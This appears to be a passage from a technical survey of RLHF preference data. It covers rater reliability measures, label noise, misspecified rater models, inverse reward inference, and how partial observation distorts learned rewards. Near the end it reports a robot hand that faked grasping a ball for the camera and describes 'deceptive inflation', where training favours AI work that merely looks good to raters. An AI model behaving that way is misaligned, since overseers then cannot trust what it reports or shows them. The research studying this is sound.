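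Finally, a rater's state can change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. This is still a hypothesis, because the public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and nobody has yet measured how strain affects preference labels. If the effect exists, raters' choices should drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and several raters should shift together when their working conditions change.

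More labels would not remove such a bias. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose chance of preferring one answer has shifted by δ, the overall chance shifts by fδ, however large the dataset. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Shared conditions also reduce independent information. N raters in teams of n provide only as much as N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters, where ρ is the correlation within a team. With 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, that is about 48 independent raters.

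### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater reliability is how much raters' judgments of the same items agree beyond chance. The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the share of judgments that match, with no correction for chance. Two of the experts comparing research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. Guessing between two equally common options would give 50%, so the corrected figure, known as kappa, is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43. The raters in *SocialArena* (2026) had four labels. All three raters matched on 39% of items and exactly two on 53%, so any two agreed about 57% of the time. Guessing evenly among four labels would give 25%, so kappa is (0.57 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.42. The 57% and the 71.4% therefore represent almost the same reliability.

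Chance agreement also depends on how common each label is. Two raters checking material for *PairPref* (2026) agreed on 199 of 200 pairs. One accepted every pair and the other accepted all but one, so the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5% and their kappa was 0. The sample had too few bad pairs to show whether the raters could recognise one, so this result doesn't prove that they were careless.

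Agreement rates from different studies can't show which task is harder, because the studies may have differed in whether they allowed ties and how similar the paired outputs were. Published rates include 73–77% for summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless chat, and 60% for music. A model can also match human labels more often than two raters agree with each other, so the study of research reports is wrong to treat its 71.4% human agreement as the highest accuracy a model can reach. Errors by either rater can lower their agreement, but a model that always predicts the usual choice loses accuracy only through errors in the label it is compared to. If each rater has a 17% chance of departing from the usual choice, two raters agree about 72% of the time, while this model would match 83% of single labels.

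Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction for chance to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to different kinds of scale:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and the expected disagreement is the average between any two ratings in the dataset. For categories, disagreement is 0 or 1. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a much smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters differ more than chance would predict. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good, and data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions.

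The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

This version, written ICC(2,1), is for a single rater. The version for the average of k raters, ICC(2,k), divides the two unwanted variances by k.

Alpha and the ICC are both lower when one rater is stricter than another, even if the strictness makes no difference to their preferences. Suppose one rater gives three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. They rank the answers identically, so a developer who needs only preference pairs would get the same pairs from both. But the squared difference between their ratings is 4 for every answer, which is also the average over all possible pairs of the six ratings, so alpha is 0. The ICC is 0.33.

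The ICC also depends on how varied the items are. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for the average of nine raters, far above what nine raters achieve on most chat answers. Almost any attentive raters will produce a high ICC on a set that mixes excellent answers with terrible ones, so a high ICC on such a set doesn't guarantee that they can reliably judge answers of similar quality.

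### The same answers read and heard

Developers often build feedback for voice assistants by having software read existing text answers aloud. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether people judge the same words alike in text and in speech. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers, and recruited 106 people, half to read and half to listen. Twelve failed a check in which one answer was nonsense, leaving 94 raters. For each of 20 prompts, a rater scored the two answers one after the other on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden, then chose a winner or a tie. Each answer received about nine ratings as text and about nine as speech.

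| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| ICC of a single rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ICC of the average of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Alpha of the slider ratings | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Median gap in ratings when a rater chose a winner | 34 points | 20 points |
| Effect of length on ratings (regression coefficient) | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Average time per prompt | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

Speech scored slightly higher than text on reliability, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was a clearer difference in the gaps between ratings, as listeners chose a winner on smaller gaps than readers did. A rule tuned on text, such as "treat anything under 25 points as a tie", would therefore discard many real preferences about speech. A more expressive voice brought listeners' rating gaps closer to readers', so the flat voice used in the main study may explain part of the difference.

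Longer answers got higher ratings in both text and audio, but the effect was about 40% stronger in text, perhaps because listeners can't skim an answer or see at a glance how long it is. Both groups also rated the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. Ratings did not drift over the 20 prompts, even though people got faster. This is mild evidence against fatigue in sessions of up to an hour, but it doesn't address strain from disturbing material, which the researchers had screened out.

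The average ratings of readers and listeners favoured the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as coin tosses would. Noise accounts for some of the mismatch, because even an average of nine ratings is imperfect. But if the two groups had shared the same preferences, reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81 would imply a correlation of about √(0.74 × 0.81) = 0.77 between their results. With normally distributed ratings, they would then pick the same winner about 78% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the ICC describes single answers and the gap between two answers may be less reliable. The researchers' own test gives better evidence that the format shifted preferences by different amounts on different prompts, with no overall direction. The winner changed on 68% of prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn and on 35% of the others. Agreement rose when both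 groups had a strong preference, so text labels may transfer to speech for clear cases, but developers shouldn't rely on them for close ones.

The researchers also collected ratings from three families of AI models. GPT-4o's average rating differed from the human average by 12.3 points for speech and 14.3 for text. An error of 12 points is large when listeners often choose a winner on a gap of 20, though Broukhim and colleagues consider AI ratings a workable substitute for human ones. The AI ratings were more convincing for deciding where human ratings are needed. A single human rating matched the full panel's winner 76–78% of the time on prompts where the AI gave the two answers very different scores, but only 49–52% of the time where the AI scores were closest. The researchers suggest two raters for prompts with an AI gap above 9 points for speech or 23 for text, and three for the rest.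 They estimate that this would save about a third of the cost on the prompts with two raters.

A follow-up experiment shows that the ICC can fall even when raters don't disagree more. When a single synthetic voice also read out the earlier conversation, the single-rater ICC fell to 0.03. Ten of the 22 raters had barely moved the slider from one answer to the next, which removed most of the variance between answers. Checking the spread of each person's ratings would have revealed this.

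### How many raters to ask

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average will be from the reliability of one rater:

R_k = k · R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · R₁)

Here R₁ is the single-rater ICC and R_k the ICC of the average of k raters. For speech, R₁ was 0.312 and each answer had 9.2 ratings on average, so the prediction is 9.2 × 0.312 / (1 + 8.2 × 0.312) = 2.87 / 3.56 = 0.81, which matches the reported figure. A developer can turn the formula round to find the number of raters for a target reliability:

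k = R_k · (1 − R₁) / (R₁ · (1 − R_k))

| Target reliability | Raters for text (R₁ = 0.241) | Raters for speech (R₁ = 0.312) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 ("moderate") | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 ("good") | 10 | 7 |
| 0.90 ("excellent") | 29 | 20 |

Broukhim and colleagues' figure of about nine raters for good reliability falls between the two columns. The estimate of R₁ is uncertain. For text, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.30, so reaching a reliability of 0.75 could take from 8 to 15 raters. A pilot with a few dozen items will give only a rough estimate.

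A reward model pools information across thousands of pairs, so for training it often makes sense to spend the money on more pairs with one or two labels each rather than on nine raters for every pair. Repeated ratings are more valuable in the test set, where each wrong label distorts the measured accuracy. Conclusions about averages can be sound even when individual labels are unreliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the human labels into random halves and found that the overall preferences from the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97.

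The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If everyone favours long answers, averaging preserves that bias, and the shared bias raises the ICC. AI raters are especially prone to shared biases. The models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with people only about 70% of the time. Adding more models would make the labels more stable but not much closer to human judgment.

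### Experts who disagree on principle

Averaging can also hide a disagreement that matters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, they scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The pooled value was 0.269, and averaging all three ratings raised it to 0.525, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on ADHD.

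The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear, with an alpha of −0.20. One gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. With an ICC of 0.087, the formula shows that 32 psychiatrists would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.75. Their average would be stable, but it could still be a compromise that hardly any of them would endorse.

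Jafari and colleagues conclude from interviews that the three psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches: one focused on avoiding harm, one on keeping the person engaged and one on cultural context. The evidence is strong for the ratings on the AI's limits, where the psychiatrists' reasons closely match their scores. It is weaker for the harm ratings, because the researchers describe the direction of that scale in two opposite ways. With only three raters, the study also can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists. A stricter rubric could make raters agree on whether an explicit reminder is necessary, but then whoever writes the rubric decides who is right. That decision should be deliberate, and keeping each expert's labels separate makes it possible to revisit.

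### How noisy existing datasets are

Most developers start with data someone else collected, often with only one label per item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
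|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures are not flip rates, because a flagged label may be correct but unlikely under the model, and an unflagged one may contain a bias that the model has also learned. Pan and colleagues also use a separate label for each answer, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. A mediocre answer can rightly win against a bad one and lose to a good one, which would look contradictory if each answer had to be labeled either good or bad. This probably inflates the two highest figures.

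A reward model's accuracy on labels it hasn't seen provides a simple check on estimates of how many labels are randomly reversed. If 48% of the labels in a dataset of comparisons were random reversals, even a perfect model could correctly predict only 52% of the labels. So if a reward model correctly predicts 70% of unseen labels, random reversals can't much exceed 30%. The check doesn't detect systematic bias, because a model can learn to predict that as well.

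In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people compared short clips of a simulated robot hand trying to turn a pen to a target position. People's choices contradicted the reward that engineers had written for the task 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, whereas random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time. The researchers call the labels exceptionally noisy.

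Noise alone would bring the figure to about 50%. With 100 labels, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, but with 1,000 it would be strong evidence that people were applying a different standard. They may have preferred smooth movements, or clips in which the hand seemed about to succeed, while the reward was based on the pen's position at each moment. A reward written by engineers can also be the wrong standard, as it was for the boat in the lagoon, so a contradiction doesn't prove that the person made a mistake.

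The trained policies' scores don't show whether the labels are mainly noise or reflect a different aim from the engineers'. The researchers' method scored about 70 and 89 on the two tasks, and an earlier method scored about 75 on both. These scores seem too high for labels that are mostly wrong, but in the pen tasks the researchers' method also trained the policy to imitate the recorded movements, which could have produced good results even if the labels contributed little. A better test would be to have the same people judge some clips again and explain their choices. If they repeat their choices and give similar reasons, they have a different aim from the engineers. If their choices change at random, or the contradictions occur mostly where the reward hardly differs between clips, the labels are mainly noise.

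### A checklist for auditing a dataset

1. Check that the dataset records who gave each label, when, how long it took and which answer came first. Store the choice by answer as well as by position, otherwise two people who liked the same answer in different positions will seem to disagree.
2. Show raters some pairs a second time, at least a few days later. About 330 repeats are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 5 percentage points, whereas 75 repeats leave a margin of about 11.
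3. Have several people rate the same random sample. Report alpha or the ICC with its confidence interval, along with the number of options, the share of ties and the results by topic. Give the number and not just a word such as "good", because Jafari and colleagues' scale calls 0.60 good while the stricter scale in the table above starts at 0.75.
4. Count how often each position wins. For AI raters, run every test pair in both orders.
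5. Count how often the longer answer wins, especially among pairs that careful raters consider equal and pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be right.
6. Mix in questions with verified answers, some of them hard, and compare ordinary raters with specialists on the same sample.
7. Look at the spread of each rater's scores and their time per item. Someone who gives nearly everything the same score contributes little information, even if they pass the attention checks.
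8. Plot the choices against time in the session, calendar date and the recent share of distressing prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch drift. Repeating a fixed set of pairs helps to separate changes in the raters from changes in the material.
9. Where raters disagree consistently, ask them why before taking a majority vote. Fix the instructions if they understood the question differently, and keep the individual labels if they hold different values.
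10. Use automatic flags to choose labels for people to recheck, not to delete labels outright. Recheck a random sample of unflagged labels too, since training methods that allow for noise need an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset.

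## When the assumed model of the rater is wrong

Fitting a reward means inferring what raters value from their choices, using a model of how they choose. This model is never quite right. Bradley–Terry assumes that the chance of choosing an answer depends only on how much better it is than the alternative, but real raters also misclick, favour long answers and overlook options. Some of these departures only change the scale of the learned reward, while others give the worse answer the higher score.

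### Random mistakes

Suppose raters who never slipped would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a reward gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. With a flip rate ε of 0.2, A wins whenever a rater prefers A and the label survives, or prefers B and the label flips:

observed rate = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) that the usual loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted choice rates match those in the data. With plenty of labels, the fitted gap is therefore ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05, which is less than half the true gap, but A still scores higher. More generally, flips turn a preference rate p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which stays on the same side of 50% as long as ε is below 0.5. A policy trained on the shrunken reward moves less towards A, as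 it would with a larger λ, so lowering λ corrects most of the error.

Flipping 20% of labels at random shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones, so rescaling the rewards can't fully correct for it. A 60% preference becomes 56%, and its reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A 99% preference becomes 79%, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. This can reverse the order of answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose A beats D 99% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats D 90% of the time. The true rewards put A 4.60 above D and B 4.39 above D, so A is slightly better than B. After the flips, A is only 1.35 above D, while B is about 2.1 above D because the gaps from B to C and from C to D are each 1.05. Direct comparisons of A with B would counteract this.

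A wrong value of β is less of a problem. If raters have a β of 2 and the developer assumes 1, every gap between learned rewards doubles, but their order stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong β also leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged when the reward is learned from demonstrations.

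The fitted reward can give qualities the wrong weights when raters judge some of them more reliably than others. Suppose the true reward is 2 points for working code and 1 point for a clear explanation. Raters judge explanations with a β of 1 but code with a β of 0.25, because bugs are hard to spot. If each pair differs in only one of these qualities, the fitted reward gives 1 point for clarity and 0.5 for working code. A clear answer with broken code then outscores a badly explained one that works, even though raters chose the working code in 62% of the pairs that tested it. A common refinement gives each rater their own β, but Liu and colleagues note that this is still a single number, fixed across all contexts. It can't represent someone who judges explanations well and code badly.

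### A steady bias

A consistent bias does more harm than random mistakes. If a short, correct answer is better than a long, vague one by 1 unit of reward, unbiased raters would choose it 73% of the time. But if length adds 1.5 to the long answer's appeal, raters behave as if the gap were 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and choose the short answer only 38% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the long answer higher.

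The table shows the chance that most labels on this pair favour the better answer, first with 20% random flips and no bias, then with the length bias and no flips.

| Labels on the pair | Random flips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 83% | 20% |
| 101 | over 99% | under 1% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Extra labels average out the flips. With the length bias, they remove the small chance of getting the right order by luck.

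A bias of 1.5 is plausible. If the preference for longer answers in *PRISM-X* were unrelated to better content, about 1,100 extra characters would produce a bias that large.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a reward of this kind as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is a feature that raters reward although it has no real bearing on acceptability, and α is the weight on the true part. In the example, length counts one and a half times as much as quality, so α is 0.4. The fault shows only when quality and length conflict.

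The model is also wrong when raters fall into opposed groups. If 60% of raters choose A nine times out of ten and the other 40% choose B nine times out of ten, A wins 58% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.32. The result would be the same if every rater chose A 58% of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues warn that methods based on pairwise preferences could have trouble learning from raters with diverse viewpoints.

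### When the rater model is nearly right

No developer will model raters exactly, so it matters whether a nearly right rater model gives a nearly right reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. It measures error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, and error in the rater model as the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts they would act.

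Their first theorem shows that a small error in the rater model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It holds for any task with continuous actions, any rater model and any set of demonstrations. However small the error allowed in the rater model, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that error in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones demonstrated, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum that the range of parameters permits.

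The example behind this is deliberately odd. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they want low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). They pick 1, so the software infers that θ is near 1. But this person would overvalue a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion if their θ were below 0.001, so their true θ could be close to 0. The interval is so narrow that they would still almost never choose from it, so their behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the model. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the overvaluation has to occur exactly at the observed actions.

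The second theorem concerns the average over the datasets a person might produce, and it assumes log-concavity. This means that as a candidate reward moves away from the best-fitting one, it explains the person's actions worse and worse, with no second peak further off. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla: making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

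expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × error in the rater model

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens. With plenty of data, the reason is simple. A reward at distance d from the best-fitting one must fit worse by at least (c/2)d². But the true reward can't fit much worse than the best one, because it falls short of a perfect prediction by exactly the error in the rater model. So (c/2)d² can't exceed that error.

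This guarantee does not ensure that the learned reward ranks answers in the right order. In the length example, the KL divergence between the raters' actual choices and those that Bradley–Terry predicts from quality alone is 0.273, and c is 0.197. The theorem limits the error in the reward gap to √(2 × 0.273 / 0.197) = 1.7. The actual error was 1.5, which was enough to put the worse answer first.

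Log-concavity fails when an action suits both low and high values of a parameter but not the values in between. Hong and colleagues found a case in a nine-cell grid where moving up from the centre is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, so someone who moves up could have a low or a high θ. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could infer a disastrously wrong reward without knowing it.

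They also tested whether more natural biases cause large errors. In three gridworlds, a simulated walker could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and the software had to infer what the goal was worth. The walker slipped 30% of the time, and either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, the software had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every test, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the rater model.

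In a test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players together and treated it as the true human. As they changed the rater model step by step from near-perfect flying to this imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because one imitation represented all ten people and the software had to infer only one number.

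Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward error by squared distance. Doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the squared distance between the original and the doubled reward can be large. A reward with tiny values is also close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Using it, they prove that even the slightest error in the assumed discount factor γ can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

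The potential-based bonuses that would have fixed the boat race help to explain this result. Such a bonus leaves behaviour unchanged only if it uses the right γ. Suppose the software assumes a γ of 0.990 and the person's is 0.989. The software can't rule out a bonus of any size, because under its assumption the bonus has no effect on behaviour. But if the bonus rewards changes in a quantity that reaches 1,000, the mismatch can add as much as 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unwanted point at every step. If the quantity were larger, a smaller mismatch could add just as much. A slight error about the effects of actions can be just as harmful.

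These are worst cases over all conceivable rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates might avoid some of them. Hong and colleagues' experiments restricted the candidates by leaving only one number unknown. The problem with γ also doesn't arise when raters compare single answers to a question, since there are no later rewards to discount. The results matter most for robots and agents that act over many steps, and only if the developer needs to know what the person wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a developer who only wants to copy an expert's behaviour can use a reward that misrepresents the expert's aims, provided it helps with the copying.

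### Mistakes that reveal what people want

Biased behaviour can even help software infer a person's reward, if the software knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how well software could infer their rewards. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, which is needed to check the inference.

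One of the simulated people walks on a small grid of slippery ice with holes and plans only five steps ahead. A distant cell is worth 4, and a nearer one is worth either 1 or nothing. A perfectly rational walker takes a detour around a hole to reach the distant cell in both cases, so the nearer cell's value can't be inferred from the route. The short-sighted walker stops at the nearer cell if it is worth 1 and makes the detour if it is worth nothing. Software that accounts for the short-sightedness can therefore infer the nearer cell's value.

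If the software assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it draws the wrong conclusion from the same kind of behaviour. A walker who looks no more than four steps ahead goes to the nearer cell because the distant one is out of sight, but the software infers that the nearer cell is worth almost as much as the distant one.

A driving simulation gave similar results. The software had to work out which of four rewards a driver had, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the software typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, because the driver merged between the same two cars whatever the reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the probability was 50%, because the driver left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and merged otherwise.

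In randomly generated tasks, seven of the eight kinds of bias could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, given the right strength of bias and enough data. But this required the software to have a correct model of the bias. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial estimates. Assuming the right kind of bias often gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong. This suggests that developers can identify the main bias first and measure its strength precisely later.

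### Options the person never had

A rater model also includes an assumption about what the person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper choosing between an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

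In Jeon and colleagues' formula for all forms of feedback, the error is in C, the set of options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot considers two kinds of shopper equally likely. The first values the plain packet 2 points more than the flashy one, and the second values the flashy packet 2 points more. If C contains both packets, the first kind would buy the flashy one 12% of the time and the second kind 88% of the time, so a purchase of the flashy packet raises the probability of the second kind from 50% to 88%. If C contains only the flashy packet, both kinds are certain to buy it, so the probability should stay at 50%.

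The same thing can happen with preference pairs. If a rater reads only the first answer and votes for it, the label looks like a preference over the second, although the rater never compared the two.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through four gridworlds with lava, while a robot made wrong assumptions about which routes the person could have shown. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot performed than one that knew the real options. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

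| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best one? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most of the wrong assumptions did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such a case, the person has only bad routes to choose from and picks the least bad one. The set of routes the robot assumes they had leaves out the worse ones they rejected and includes better ones they couldn't have taken. Their choice looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that they prefer long routes through lava.

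Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few. If the robot's list includes everything the person could really do, it also includes what they rejected, so their choice will look better than at least one alternative. But assuming too many options can also cause errors, as in the peanut mistake. The data support the advice mainly as a way to avoid the disasters in the last row, since the difference between the first two rows is tiny compared with the variation between cases. Where possible, the robot should ask the person what options they had.

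Raters can also be wrong about what the AI can do. A rater who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it take the long way round, even if it could manage the short cut. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In simulations, raters were often mistaken to assume that the agent would act perfectly. Developers should therefore tell raters what the system can and can't do before asking them to compare its behaviour.

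### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from biases

Knowing a rater's bias is valuable, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that software cannot learn both the bias and the reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. We observe only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward and planner fit it equally well. The table lists four explanations for a rater who always picks the true answer.

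| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| True answers | Picks what they want |
| False answers | Picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing | Picks true answers out of habit |
| To do whatever they in fact do | Picks what they want |

More data can't show which is right, because all four predict every choice the rater will ever make. In fact, any reward fits any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Whatever policy an AI then follows, it will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward that fits the evidence.

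Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Given the behaviour, a planner that ignores the reward takes little extra code, so the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are errors and how large those errors are.

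The argument that sensible explanations are longer is not a proof, because a person's real values and biases could be very complicated and still give the shortest program that generates their behaviour. The result about opposites is stronger. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity gives at most a very weak reason to think that someone wants true answers rather than false ones.

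Software therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what counts as reasonable behaviour that can't come from observation alone. Bradley–Terry assumes that, more often than not, people choose what they value. This rules out a rater who wants false answers but always picks true ones. It doesn't settle whether a preference for long answers is a bias or something the raters value, so the developer has to decide that on other grounds.

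### Trying to learn the biases

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for the weakest assumptions that would make it possible to learn people's biases. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. Software that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

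The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They tried two ways to learn the planner. In the first, they gave the software the person's reward in 7,000 tasks. It learned the planner from those and used it to infer the reward in 1,000 others. In the second, they gave the software none of the rewards, but started it with a planner trained to be optimal. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. Starting with an optimal planner assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

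They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in gridworlds. Six acted without random noise, one optimally and five with a bias. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot would earn by acting on the inferred reward, averaged over the kinds of people in each group.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
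| Assume the person is optimal, exact planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Assume the person is optimal, approximate planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality, approximate planning | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner and the rewards together | 87% | 86% | 86% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But it required a neural network that could only plan approximately, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from this approximation far outweighed the benefit. Their results support that conclusion only for people without noise, where exact planning earned 96% despite ignoring their biases. For noisy people, both learning methods did far better than exact planning with the wrong assumption. Since real raters are noisy, the idea looks more promising than the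 researchers' summary suggests, although they tested it only on simulated people in simple grids.

The second method needs its extra assumption. Without the optimal starting point, the rewards it inferred earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet when the simulated person was optimal, this version predicted 72% of their moves in new layouts, more than any other method (the next best predicted 64%), so it had learned to predict the person's moves without learning what they wanted.

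## When raters cannot see or foresee the result

Careful, unbiased raters can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see what matters. In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. People who rate today's assistants often have the same problem. An assistant that installs software or searches the web does much of its work in the background, and people who ask a chatbot for advice usually rate the reply before acting on it.

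### How a partial view changes the reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does with feedback from such raters. In their model, the AI goes through a sequence of events s with a true return G(s), but the rater sees only some observations o, such as a log file. From these the rater forms a belief B(s|o), the probability that each possible sequence of events lies behind the observations. The rater then values the observations at the expected return under that belief:

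V(o) = Σ B(s|o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over all the possible sequences. When the rater compares two sets of observations, their choice follows Boltzmann rationality as before, but with these values in place of the true returns:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ( β · (V(o) − V(o′)) )

This rater knows what they want and judges sensibly by what they can see. The problem is that the standard training method assumes the rater saw the events themselves. If the same events always produce the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the apparent return V(o), where o is what the rater saw of s. Training then favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater. DPO has the same problem because its implicit reward is learned from the same choices.

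### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater may value a piece of work too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues call the excess the overestimation error and the shortfall the underestimation error, and they average each over everything a policy does. For any policy,

apparent return = true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

They use these averages to define two faults, both relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more and its apparent return is higher. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less but its true return is lower. "Deceptive" here means only that training has favoured behaviour that gives raters false beliefs, without implying any intent by the AI.

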